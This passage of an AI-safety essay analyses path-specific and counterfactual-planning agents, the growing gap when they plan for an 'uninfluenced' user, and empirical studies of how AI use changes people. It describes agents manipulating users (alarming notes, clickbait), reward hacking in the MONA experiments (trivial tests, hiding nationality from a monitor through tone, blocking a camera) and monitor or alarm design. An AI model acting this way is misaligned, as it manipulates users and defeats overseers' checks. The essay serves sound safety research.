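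Holtman replied that "weird" would be a better word than "incoherent". A causal model of this sort always computes a score for each action. He suggested that the most obvious implementation would show the owner miming, perhaps holding a rope with no kite attached. Holtman regards coherence as a matter of degree, and thinks that a carefully chosen distortion can suppress a dangerous incentive while leaving the agent fairly good at its job. But he conceded that the score may be strange, because parts of the altered model can end up operating far outside the conditions they were trained on. The resulting actions could be ineffective, inappropriate or even dangerous.

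Collman agreed that such models are coherent in their own terms. His point was that they don't correspond to any distribution over real worlds, and he worried about the decisions they would lead to.

A constructed example shows how bad those decisions can be. Suppose the agent gains 1 by burning the kite to tidy the lawn, and gains 10 if the owner wins a kite-flying contest. With the kite, the owner has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 to the agent. If the diagram makes the contest depend on the owner's moves, the agent values the contest at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 whatever it does. It therefore scores burning the kite at 5.5 and leaving it alone at 4.5, and burns it, although the true values are 1 for burning it and 5 for leaving it alone.

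Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind the theory, accepted that the model is incoherent but thought this mattered less than Collman feared, because the fault appears only when the agent decides. Its learning is separate, so it can still build and keep improving an accurate picture of how its actions affect people. Hubinger also accepted that the agent might cause serious harm to gain a small benefit, but he expected it to do so openly during training, where developers could see and correct the problem. The theory was meant to rule out deception, and he mainly had in mind an agent that imitates or simulates other systems. Such an agent doesn't need to change anybody's options.

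This defence is reasonable for a simulator but much weaker for an agent that works with people, because the agent makes its plans when the model is incoherent. The drafting assistant could have a perfect record of its user's habits and still plan for the user as they would have been without its influence.

A path-specific objective distorts the model of the kite's owner less, because it cuts only the links to the delicate state, not those to everything the person does. If the owner's fondness for kites is delicate and the kite is part of the robust state, the model predicts how someone who is still just as fond of kites would behave without one. Such a person could exist, though they may seem oddly calm. The problem returns when the delicate state overlaps with something that the designers have left free to change.

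### A player with changed skills and unchanged opinions

The mobile game in Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* has this overlap. The designers want the matchmaking agent to ignore its effect on how a new player ranks the weapons, $R$, but they leave the player's knowledge of how to play, $K$, free to change.

This causes no difficulty with the flashy sword. The player learns that swords are useful whichever sword the opponent carries, so $K$ is the same in both cases. The agent has to predict what someone with that knowledge and the original ranking would buy. Players who lost to an ordinary longsword are real examples.

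With the flashy mace, the two variables change together:

| | Knowledge of play | Ranking of weapons | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| After losing to a longsword | Swords | Equal | Longsword |
| After losing to a mace | Maces | Mace higher | Mace |
| The person the agent must plan for | Maces | Equal | Never observed |

In the third case, besides having too little data, the agent must imagine someone who has changed their mind in one part of the model but not in the other, because both variables record some of the player's judgement about swords and maces. If the player took up the mace because they thought it was better, the model describes a person who acts on an opinion they don't hold.

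This case is less extreme than the kite, because someone could learn to use a mace while thinking it no better than a sword, like the artist who buys one for its looks. How incoherent the model is depends on how much the two variables overlap, which supports Holtman's view that coherence comes in degrees.

In his own treatment of the game, Holtman also applies the same construction to the player's knowledge, so the agent plans for someone whose ranking and knowledge are both unchanged. He thinks this helps solve the problem of unlikely counterfactual people. Such a person is possible, since every player was like that before the match. But the actual player has learned something from losing, and the agent now ignores that as well. Holding more of the person fixed can therefore make an incoherent plan coherent but wasted.

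### What "as if uninfluenced" can mean

The instruction to plan as if a person were uninfluenced is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what else should change to make that true. Armstrong compares this to a juror's situation. During a trial, a journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. The juror is supposed to reason as if the accused had not been at the brawl, but can do so in several ways.

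On a causal reading, the juror sets the accused's part in the brawl to "false" and cuts its links to whatever might have caused it, but keeps everything else they have observed, including what they heard from the journalist and the judge. If there was no brawl, the best explanation of the journalist's and the judge's behaviour might be a conspiracy to frame the accused, in which case the accused is innocent.

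An evidential reading treats the accused's absence as a newly discovered fact and cuts no causal links, so the juror also has to revise their beliefs about causes. If the accused has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part in the brawl, the juror needs another explanation for the tattoo, such as Armstrong's imagined mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep.

A closest-world reading makes only the necessary changes, including changes to the juror's own observations. In the nearest world without the brawl, the journalist never mentioned it and the accused has no tattoo. This is the most natural interpretation of what the judge meant, but it requires some measure of how close two worlds are, which Armstrong leaves for later work.

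The same differences arise for the drafting assistant. Suppose its user has checked three of the last ten drafts, and it must plan as if they still checked nine in ten. If it sets the checking rate to 0.9 and then tries to explain its records, it finds that they had a probability of about nine in a million. Suppose there was originally a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user was too busy to check more than 30% of drafts. Given the records, that explanation now has a probability of about 97%. The assistant then predicts that the user will check about 32% of drafts, which is close to the truth, but its forecast again includes the effect of its own influence, now attributed to the user being busy.

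The path-specific formula uses the causal reading but can avoid this problem. The designers estimate the chance factors from the true model before substituting the baseline value. The assistant doesn't use its records as evidence inside the altered model, so it doesn't have to explain them away.

The order of these steps also matters for a reason raised in the discussion of Taylor's objective. A fair coin determines whether someone will press a button. The agent sees how the coin lands, then makes either a paperclip, which is useful only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is useful only if it isn't. A useful paperclip is worth 3 and a useful staple 2. Taylor's agent always makes paperclips, for an average of 1.5, because it treats the button as independent of everything it has observed. An agent that followed the coin would average 2.5. Taylor's agent has no influence on the button,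 so ignoring the coin loses value without removing any incentive. The path-specific formula avoids this loss because it computes the baseline with the same random outcomes, including the coin flip.

An evidential reading would use the coin, but it would also draw false conclusions about the past. Users who remain vigilant are often those who keep finding errors, so an assistant that treated its user's vigilance as evidence might infer that its recent drafts had been worse than they were. An evidential reading can also give the agent a new way to cheat. A later comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes an agent that enters a lottery and arranges for someone to press the button if it loses. If the agent then supposes that nobody has pressed the button, it concludes that it has won. The agent can make almost any outcome look likely by tying it to the event it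 was supposed not to influence.

On the closest-world reading, the assistant's plans would at least suit a possible user, but more than one world may seem close. Suppose it would cost 40 for the assistant to check the next 20 drafts itself. In one world, the user's employer requires checks, so the user goes on checking 90% of drafts, and leaving the 20 to them would cost 10. In another, the user is new and still checks 90% of drafts, but the habit will weaken as before, and leaving the 20 to them would cost about 42. The choice of world can therefore reverse the plan. The second world also includes changes that the assistant's own drafts will cause, which the designers wanted it to ignore, so the closest world has to be one where the assistant doesn't influence the user in the future as well as in the past.

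When an agent has influenced someone for years, changing a few facts won't produce a convincing uninfluenced version of them. Armstrong discusses a juror who is an old friend of the accused and watched the brawl. He suggests this juror should reason from the closest model of someone without that knowledge, such as an ordinary juror judging an ordinary defendant. An assistant could similarly plan for a typical new user. Such a user could exist and is easy to describe, but the assistant would have to set aside most of what it knows about the person it works for.

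Some "as if" instructions don't have these problems. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes methods that can make an agent behave as if an event, such as a shutdown, were certain or impossible. *Counterfactual control incentives* mentions a version in which the event is random and still in the future. Present observations give no information about such an event, so the agent can assume either outcome without contradicting what it has observed. A person's tastes and habits are much harder to treat this way, because they already show in what the person has done.

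## How the gap grows over long interactions

A small change in a user hardly matters to a plan for one letter, but an assistant may draft hundreds of letters for the same person. If its designers freeze their model of the user at the start, the gap depends on how much each interaction changes the user and how much of that change lasts until the next interaction.

### Levelling off, steady growth and acceleration

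A simple model uses one number for each of these. Let $g(t)$ be the gap after $t$ interactions, with no gap at the start. Then

$$g(t+1) = \lambda g(t) + b,$$

where $b$ is the push from each interaction and $\lambda$ is the share of the earlier change that persists. Only change beyond the baseline counts towards $b$.

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the person moves part of the way back towards the baseline between interactions. A larger gap loses more in this way, until each interaction only replaces what has faded since the last one. The gap then levels off at $b/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, nothing fades and the gap grows steadily, reaching $bt$ after $t$ interactions. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the gap grows by more each time. With a push of 0.01, or one percentage point per interaction, the gaps are:

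| Interactions | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | at its limit |

A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so steady and accelerating growth can only describe the gap until it reaches that limit. With $\lambda = 1.02$, the modeled gap reaches 1 after 56 interactions. The values in the three columns are still close after 10 interactions, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short trial.

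The factor $\lambda$ can exceed 1 when a change makes the person easier to change further. Suppose that a share $s$ of the gap $g$ persists and that each interaction adds $b + kg$ instead of $b$, perhaps because a user who trusts the assistant more also questions it less. The model keeps the same form, with $\lambda = s + k$. If 97% of the gap persists and $k$ is 0.05, $\lambda$ is 1.02.

The chance that the drafting assistant's user checks a draft falls as $0.9 \times 0.95^t$, which fits the model exactly, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $b = -0.045$. The gap therefore levels off, but at $-0.045/0.05 = -0.9$, which means the user has stopped checking altogether, so knowing that a gap will level off is of little use without knowing the level.

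### From a wrong response to a wrong forecast

In a long plan, one unexpected response can put the agent in a situation it did not foresee, and everything afterwards may go differently. Researchers in reinforcement learning bound the resulting error with a standard result called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit it to 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh and give a version for plans with a fixed number of steps.

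The lemma compares the reward a fixed policy gets in the real world with the reward it gets in an imperfect model. The reward at each of the $H$ steps is between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error, at any step, in the probability that the model gives to any set of outcomes. If the only uncertain outcome is whether a person says yes or no, $\varepsilon$ is the largest size of the gap.

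To see where the bound comes from, pair the model's responses with the real ones so that they agree as often as the probabilities allow. At each step, they then disagree with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The forecast matches reality until the first disagreement. If this comes at step $h$, counting from 0, it can affect the $H - h - 1$ rewards still to come, each by at most 1. The total error in the forecast is therefore at most

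$$\varepsilon\,[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 0] = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

Lobel and Parr have a 4 instead of the 2 because their measure of the error is twice as large. If a response also affects the reward at its own step, $H - 1$ becomes $H + 1$, which makes little difference in a long plan.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.45 for 10 steps and 49.5 for 100, so ten times as many steps allow 110 times as much error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods look fewer than 10 steps ahead in a learned model.

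The bound is an upper limit, and for long plans it can be far too high. At 300 steps it is 448.5, although no plan of that length can earn more than 300. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof keeps adding new errors even after the forecast has already gone wrong. Their own bound avoids this:

$$H - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

This gives 36.6 for 100 steps and about 205 for 300. The paper also describes a case that reaches the limit. In the real world, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it has a probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The forecast is this bad only because a single move to that state eliminates all later reward.

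The bound also limits how much the agent can lose by planning with the model and choosing a worse plan. If no forecast is wrong by more than $B$, the forecast may be up to $B$ too high for the chosen plan and up to $B$ too low for the best plan. Lobel and Parr therefore give $2B$ as the maximum loss.

### When the error grows during the plan

The lemma uses the largest error at any step, but an agent that keeps changing someone makes larger errors later in the plan. The finite-horizon version in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) makes it easy to allow for this, because it adds up the errors step by step. Suppose that the error at step $h$ is at most $\delta h$, as it is with $\lambda = 1$ and a push of size $\delta$. The error at each step still affects at most $H - h - 1$ later rewards, so the sum is

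$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \delta h\,(H-h-1) = \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)(H-2)}{6} \approx \frac{\delta H^3}{6}.$$

Doubling the length of a long plan multiplies this bound by about eight, compared with four when the error is constant:

| Steps | Constant error of 0.001 | Error growing by 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 200 | 19.9 | 131.3 |

This is also an upper limit, and it stops being informative once it exceeds $H$. If the gap levels off instead, the size of the error never exceeds $b/(1-\lambda)$, so the quadratic bound applies with $\varepsilon = b/(1-\lambda)$.

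The anchor determines how much past change enters the sum. Suppose nothing fades, each interaction adds 0.001 to the gap, and the agent makes a 10-step plan after 100 interactions. If the designers froze the person at the start, the plan begins with an error of 0.1 and the bound is 4.62. If they project the person from the present, the plan begins with no error and the bound is 0.12. Re-projecting often therefore keeps forecasts for short plans fairly accurate even when the person has changed a great deal, but it helps much less with long plans.

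*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that researchers who want smaller errors should improve how the model learns, since a tighter analysis won't help much. The designers of a path-specific agent can't reduce errors from future shifts this way, because the agent has to ignore those shifts.

### Fifty drafts

The drafting assistant shows what a growing gap can cost when the model of the user is frozen at nine checks in ten. The assistant leaves every check to the user, and its forecast for 50 drafts is a cost of 25. The realised cost is

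$$\sum_{t=0}^{49} 5\left(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95^t\right) \approx 167.$$

By the fiftieth draft, the user checks about 7% of the time. On average, 3.3 serious errors get through, compared with the 0.5 the assistant predicted.

An assistant with a correct model would rely on the user to check the first eight drafts and check the rest itself, because the user's chance of checking falls below the 0.6 threshold at the ninth draft.

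| Drafts | Forecast cost | Realised cost, leaving every check to the user | Realised cost, checking from the ninth draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 10 | 42 | 34 |
| 50 | 25 | 167 | 94 |
| 100 | 50 | 411 | 194 |

Over 50 drafts, the actual loss is 142 higher than forecast. Miscoordination accounts for about 73 of this, and the other 69 would remain even if the assistant made the best choices. If the interaction lasts 19 drafts or more, the assistant would have done better to check every draft from the start, even though each check adds 2 to the loss.

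The excess over the forecast grows from about 9 after 10 drafts to 32 after 20, then by about 4.5 per draft once the user has almost stopped checking. It stays far below the cubic bound, which allows an excess of more than 4,000 here even though the total for 50 drafts can't exceed 250. The bound is so loose because a missed error in one letter has no effect on the next. When tasks are separate like this, the errors simply add up, and designers who know how the gap grows can estimate the total directly.

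The frozen model leads to a bad choice only if enough of the change persists between drafts. Leaving the check to the user remains the better choice as long as the gap stays below 0.3 in size. If the push stays at 0.045 per draft but the user regains more of the habit between drafts, so that $\lambda$ is 0.85 or less, the gap never passes 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the user's checking settles at about 68%. Fifty drafts then cost about 76, three times the forecast, but no other plan would do better.

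### How AI changes people while they use it

To estimate $\lambda$, researchers have to test people after they stop using the AI as well as during use. In the drafting example, a user whose habit partly recovers between drafts could produce the same curve as one who permanently loses 5% of the remaining habit with each draft. Their results would differ only after the drafts stop.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which people's judgements shifted towards an AI's bias within a single session. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A neural network trained on earlier participants' answers, which leaned slightly towards "more sad", gave that answer for 65% of the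 sets. Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before they saw the network's. The share of "more sad" in these first answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People paired with human partners showed no such rise.

This is good evidence of a push, but it doesn't show which regime applies. The rise of about two points per block is consistent with both steady growth and slow fading. With $\lambda = 0.95$, six pushes would add up to 5.3 times the first, compared with 6 times if nothing faded, and a study of this size could not detect the difference. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment doesn't show the effect compounding, because they trained the network on one group, tested its influence on another, and did not retrain it on the people it had influenced. They also leave open whether the bias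 lasts beyond the session.

Useful help changes people as well. In a second task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and the improvement grew over five blocks. An agent that still planned around their original ability would underestimate them. Participants also thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally. Designers therefore can't rely on asking users how much they have changed.

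### Doctors with and without AI

Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, have followed people for months. They mainly measure the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

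If the AI caused the whole fall, an agent that used the earlier rate would overestimate these doctors' rate by six percentage points. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several of these differences. Zhou notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect detection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that season and longer-term trends could explain the result, and it found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

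A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

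Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary, which would put it in the levelling-off regime. A temporary loss would reconcile the two studies, but they would also be compatible if the Polish decline had nothing to do with AI. The Norwegian trial can't show which explanation is right because it did not test doctors without AI during the period when they were using it. Some inexperienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase. A stronger design would repeatedly test the same doctors without AI, during the period of use and after it.

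Doctors' responses to an AI can also change within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a hospital centre in Montreal. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9% in a doctor's first three examinations of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40%. General tiredness would probably have affected both groups, so repeated alerts are a plausible cause, although the study was not an experiment on alerts. Most of the effect seems to wear off overnight, since the higher rate comes from the start of many different days. The gap would level off each day and largely disappear by the next morning.

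### How long persuasion lasts

Experiments on AI persuasion come closer to measuring $\lambda$, because each person talks with a chatbot once and researchers test them again later. The size of the immediate effect is weak evidence about path-specific agents, since these chatbots were told to persuade. How quickly the effect fades may be more relevant, because a changed opinion can last whether or not anyone intended the change.

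In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a chatbot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The chat about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them. When 924 of the participants answered again a week later, most of the effect had gone. About 0.15 standard deviations remained, mainly among the more extreme partisans. Here $\lambda$ is clearly below 1, at least over a week without another conversation.

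Changes of opinion on political issues seem to last longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested British adults who had talked with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) retested 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation, with a median of 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

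$\lambda$ also depends heavily on the time between interactions. If an effect fades at a constant rate and 36% to 42% of it remains after 30 days, as in these results, the daily $\lambda$ is about 0.97. The total effect of repeating the same push every day would then level off at 30 to 35 times the effect of one push, compared with about 5 times for weekly pushes. An agent that talks to a person every day could therefore build up a large gap even if each effect fades.

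A constant rate doesn't fit the longer follow-up, though. At the first month's rate, less than a thousandth of the effect would be left after 10 months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and issues. Still, it suggests that part of a change fades within weeks while the rest lasts much longer. The gap from the part that fades would soon level off, but the lasting part would behave almost as if $\lambda = 1$ over the months in which an assistant might work with someone.

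These studies did not test the effect of repeated persuasion on the same issue over months. If every conversation left another 1.9 points, 10 conversations would leave 19, more than the immediate effect of one. Later conversations may well add less, because the person has already heard the arguments.

One small study found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. For acts rated severely, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale right after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 who returned. Compared with acts in the control condition, the shift was about 0.47 points both times, which suggests a $\lambda$ close to 1. Teng and colleagues describe the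 effect as strengthening, which would suggest acceleration, but the second drop was not significant, and the control ratings fell by the same 0.17 points over those two weeks.

The sample is small, and the ratings might have moved in the same direction without the chatbot. It argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second try anyway. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out, but the control acts had less extreme first ratings, so they are not an ideal comparison.

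### Weeks of daily use

The gap could also grow faster if using an AI made people want to use it more. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less, but their attachment grew and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The paper suggests that such models may create self-reinforcing demand.

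This fits a $\lambda$ above 1, but growing attachment alone would also fit steady growth or the early part of levelling off. Showing acceleration would require attachment to rise by more each week, or greater attachment to make the next conversation more influential. Because enjoyment and attachment move in opposite directions, one value of $\lambda$ may not describe everything about a person. An agent with an outdated model of this user could overestimate how much they enjoy a conversation and underestimate how likely they are to start another.

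Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a type of conversation and either text or one of two kinds of voice. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start. But people chose how much to use it, so those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

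In the study, a one-point difference in people's initial dependence predicted a difference of 0.76 at the end. This figure measures how much of the initial difference between people persisted, whatever caused it. It is not an estimate of $\lambda$, because it does not measure how much of the chatbot's influence lasted.

Average use stayed close to 5.3 minutes a day throughout the four weeks, with no general sign of growing demand. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because participants had to do five minutes a day and most did little more. Researchers could detect acceleration more easily among the heaviest users, one of whom averaged almost 28 minutes a day, but only by tracking each person's use and dependence from week to week.

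## Ways to narrow the gap and what each gives up

Making a new projection of the person at each decision removes the error from past shifts but not from future ones. Five other options differ in which errors they remove, whether they give the agent a reason to influence people again, and which abilities they give up.

| Correction | Error from past shifts | Error from future shifts | Reason to influence people | What it gives up |
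|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark fewer things as delicate | Removed for whatever is unmarked | Removed for whatever is unmarked | Returns for whatever is unmarked | Protection of those things |
| Learn with an accurate model, choose with a false one | Removed if plans start from the present | Remains | Stays absent | Use of what the agent knows |
| Plan over short horizons | Removed | Removed within the horizon | Remains within the horizon | Long-term plans |
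| Penalise induced changes | Removed if the model of people is good | Removed if the model of people is good | Weaker, with a new reason to hold people in place | Some performance and some welcome changes |
| Forbid induced changes | Never arises | Never arises | Only to hold people in place | Most useful actions |

### Marking fewer things as delicate

The agent mispredicts people only where their responses depend on something its designers marked as delicate. In the drafting example, the designers could stop protecting the user's habit of checking. The assistant would then use the user's current rate of checking in its predictions, and would predict the decline.

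It would also regain its reason to frighten the user. Suppose it can attach an alarming note to a draft, at a cost of 1, and the user immediately goes back to checking nine drafts in ten. The habit then weakens as before. Over 50 drafts, an assistant that predicts all this correctly does best by sending 16 notes, one after every three drafts. Its total cost is then about 52, compared with a minimum of about 94 without notes, though neither figure includes the user's distress.

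It is safer to stop marking a habit as delicate when the agent can't easily influence it, or when influencing it would do little harm. But this may not fix the forecast. If the user checks less because they trust the assistant more, and their trust is still marked as delicate, the assistant will go on computing the checking rate from the trust they would have had without its influence. Farquhar and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to divide real settings into variables, and that deciding which variables are delicate is ethically complicated.

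Marking too little also leaves the agent other ways to do harm. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, people can correct a paperclip-making agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the designers make the agent indifferent to the signal the terminal will send. The agent then gains nothing by faking the signal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply cheaper metal nearby. Similarly, if a recommender's designers protected users' opinions but not their sleep, it could leave the opinions alone and get clicks by keeping people up late.

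### An accurate model that doesn't choose

Holtman's designs separate what the agent learns from what it plans with. The agent records what it did and what followed. From this record, $o$, a learning system $\mathcal{L}$ produces a function $L$ that predicts how the real world responds to actions. The agent then builds a planning world, which starts from the present state $s$ and uses $L$, but in which the designers have rerouted or deleted some of the arrows. It finds the best policy for the planning world, $\pi^*_p$, and follows it in the real one:

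$$\pi(o, s) = \pi^*_p(s), \qquad L = \mathcal{L}(o).$$

For the agent with the input terminal, the designers reroute the arrows in the planning model so that the current reward function scores every future step. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a reward function that gives $10^{10000}$ per step. Installing the new function scores far higher in the unaltered model, but it yields no reward in the altered one, so the agent makes paperclips.

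When applied to people, this arrangement removes the error from past shifts, because every plan starts from the person as they are and the record includes how changed people behave. The error from future shifts stays, because the designers put it there deliberately. The altered planning world can also produce unintended errors. Holtman describes simulations in which the modelled people physically attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work in the planning world. These attacks had complex and counter-intuitive effects on what the agent did in the real world.

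Since the accurate model already exists, it could perhaps warn a supervisor when a plan relies on a false forecast. The alarms in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead take their figures from the planning world. One stops the agent if its forecast score exceeds a limit, to guard against a sudden growth in its power. Another adds up the forecast chances that the agent will enter a forbidden zone between 50 and 500 steps ahead. If the drafting assistant's user were about to stop checking, the planning world would still contain a vigilant user, so neither alarm would detect the problem.

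A more suitable alarm would run the chosen plan through both the planning model and an accurate one. For the plan to leave 20 drafts to the user, the planning model forecasts a penalty of 27, while an accurate model would forecast 53. From that difference, the supervisor would know before the first draft that the plan depends on a habit that won't last. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal the same problem without a second model, but only after some bad letters had gone out.

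If the agent responds to a warning by proposing new plans until the accurate forecast looks good, the plan is again being selected using the accurate forecast, and the incentive to manipulate people returns. In the panda example, a supervisor who saw that the panda posts would bring in 2 clicks instead of 0.66 might well decide to show them. An alarm that went off only when the accurate forecast was worse than the planning forecast would have a milder version of this fault. It would stop plans only if changing people made their results worse, so the plans that got through would tend to be manipulative. It would be safer to stop any plan for which the two forecasts differ greatly, in either direction, and to leave the alarm out of the planning world so that the agent doesn't plan around it. Such an alarm would also stop plans that change people for the better.

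All this assumes that the accurate model is in fact accurate. Holtman considers perfect learning generally impossible in complex real environments, and an assistant that has only worked with vigilant users has little evidence of how they become careless.

Designers can also choose a false model whose errors do little harm. Holtman suggests giving the people in the planning world weapons they lack in reality, which would make the agent less likely to start a fight. The drafting assistant's designers could have it assume that its user never checks anything. It would then check every draft itself, at a cost of 100 over 50 drafts. That is close to the 94 possible without notes, and much better than the 167 that results from assuming the user checks nine in ten. The assumption doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, so it creates no incentive. But the designers have to know in advance which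 mistake is dangerous, and this isn't always obvious. Holtman warns that making the modelled people stronger may make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous.

### Planning over short horizons

If an agent looks only a few steps ahead, most of the benefit of changing someone arrives after its plan ends, so its designers might let it predict people accurately. Holtman describes an agent that acts indefinitely but never plans more than $N$ steps ahead. It doesn't start anything that would only bring benefits after those $N$ steps, which makes it easier to oversee but less useful.

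However, a short horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes two ways it can reduce that incentive and one way it can increase it. First, some kinds of influence take more steps than the agent can plan. Second, others don't raise the agent's total reward within its horizon. Showing Bob his first conspiracy theory loses the AI 100 points and each later one gains it 100, so influencing him raises its total only if it plans more than two steps ahead. Third, a short horizon can exclude the later drawbacks of influence. In the clickbait example, an agent serves clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

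The paper also proves a result for simple deterministic settings in which a person has one of two standards and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an agent that scores each moment by the person's standard at that moment will always have an incentive to cause the change, given a long enough horizon.

The drafting assistant would send notes that frighten its user even if it looked only one draft ahead. The penalty is 1 for sending a note and 0.5 for leaving the check to a newly alarmed user, a total of 1.5, compared with 2 for doing the check itself. With this short horizon, it would send a note after every five drafts instead of every three, for a total of nine over 50 drafts. The short horizon would prevent this only if the penalty for a note were more than 1.5.

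*MONA* tries to recover some of what a short horizon loses. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent takes the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and the agent has no reason to pursue long plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

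How much ability the agent loses this way depends on the overseer. If the approvals equal the true long-run value of each action under the best policy, the agent learns a policy that is just as good. If they equal the value under some expert's policy, it does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn excellent moves that look bad to the overseer. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder.

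The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

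In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its own rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

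The third experiment used a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but the one-step agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approvals, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons did it well without cheating.

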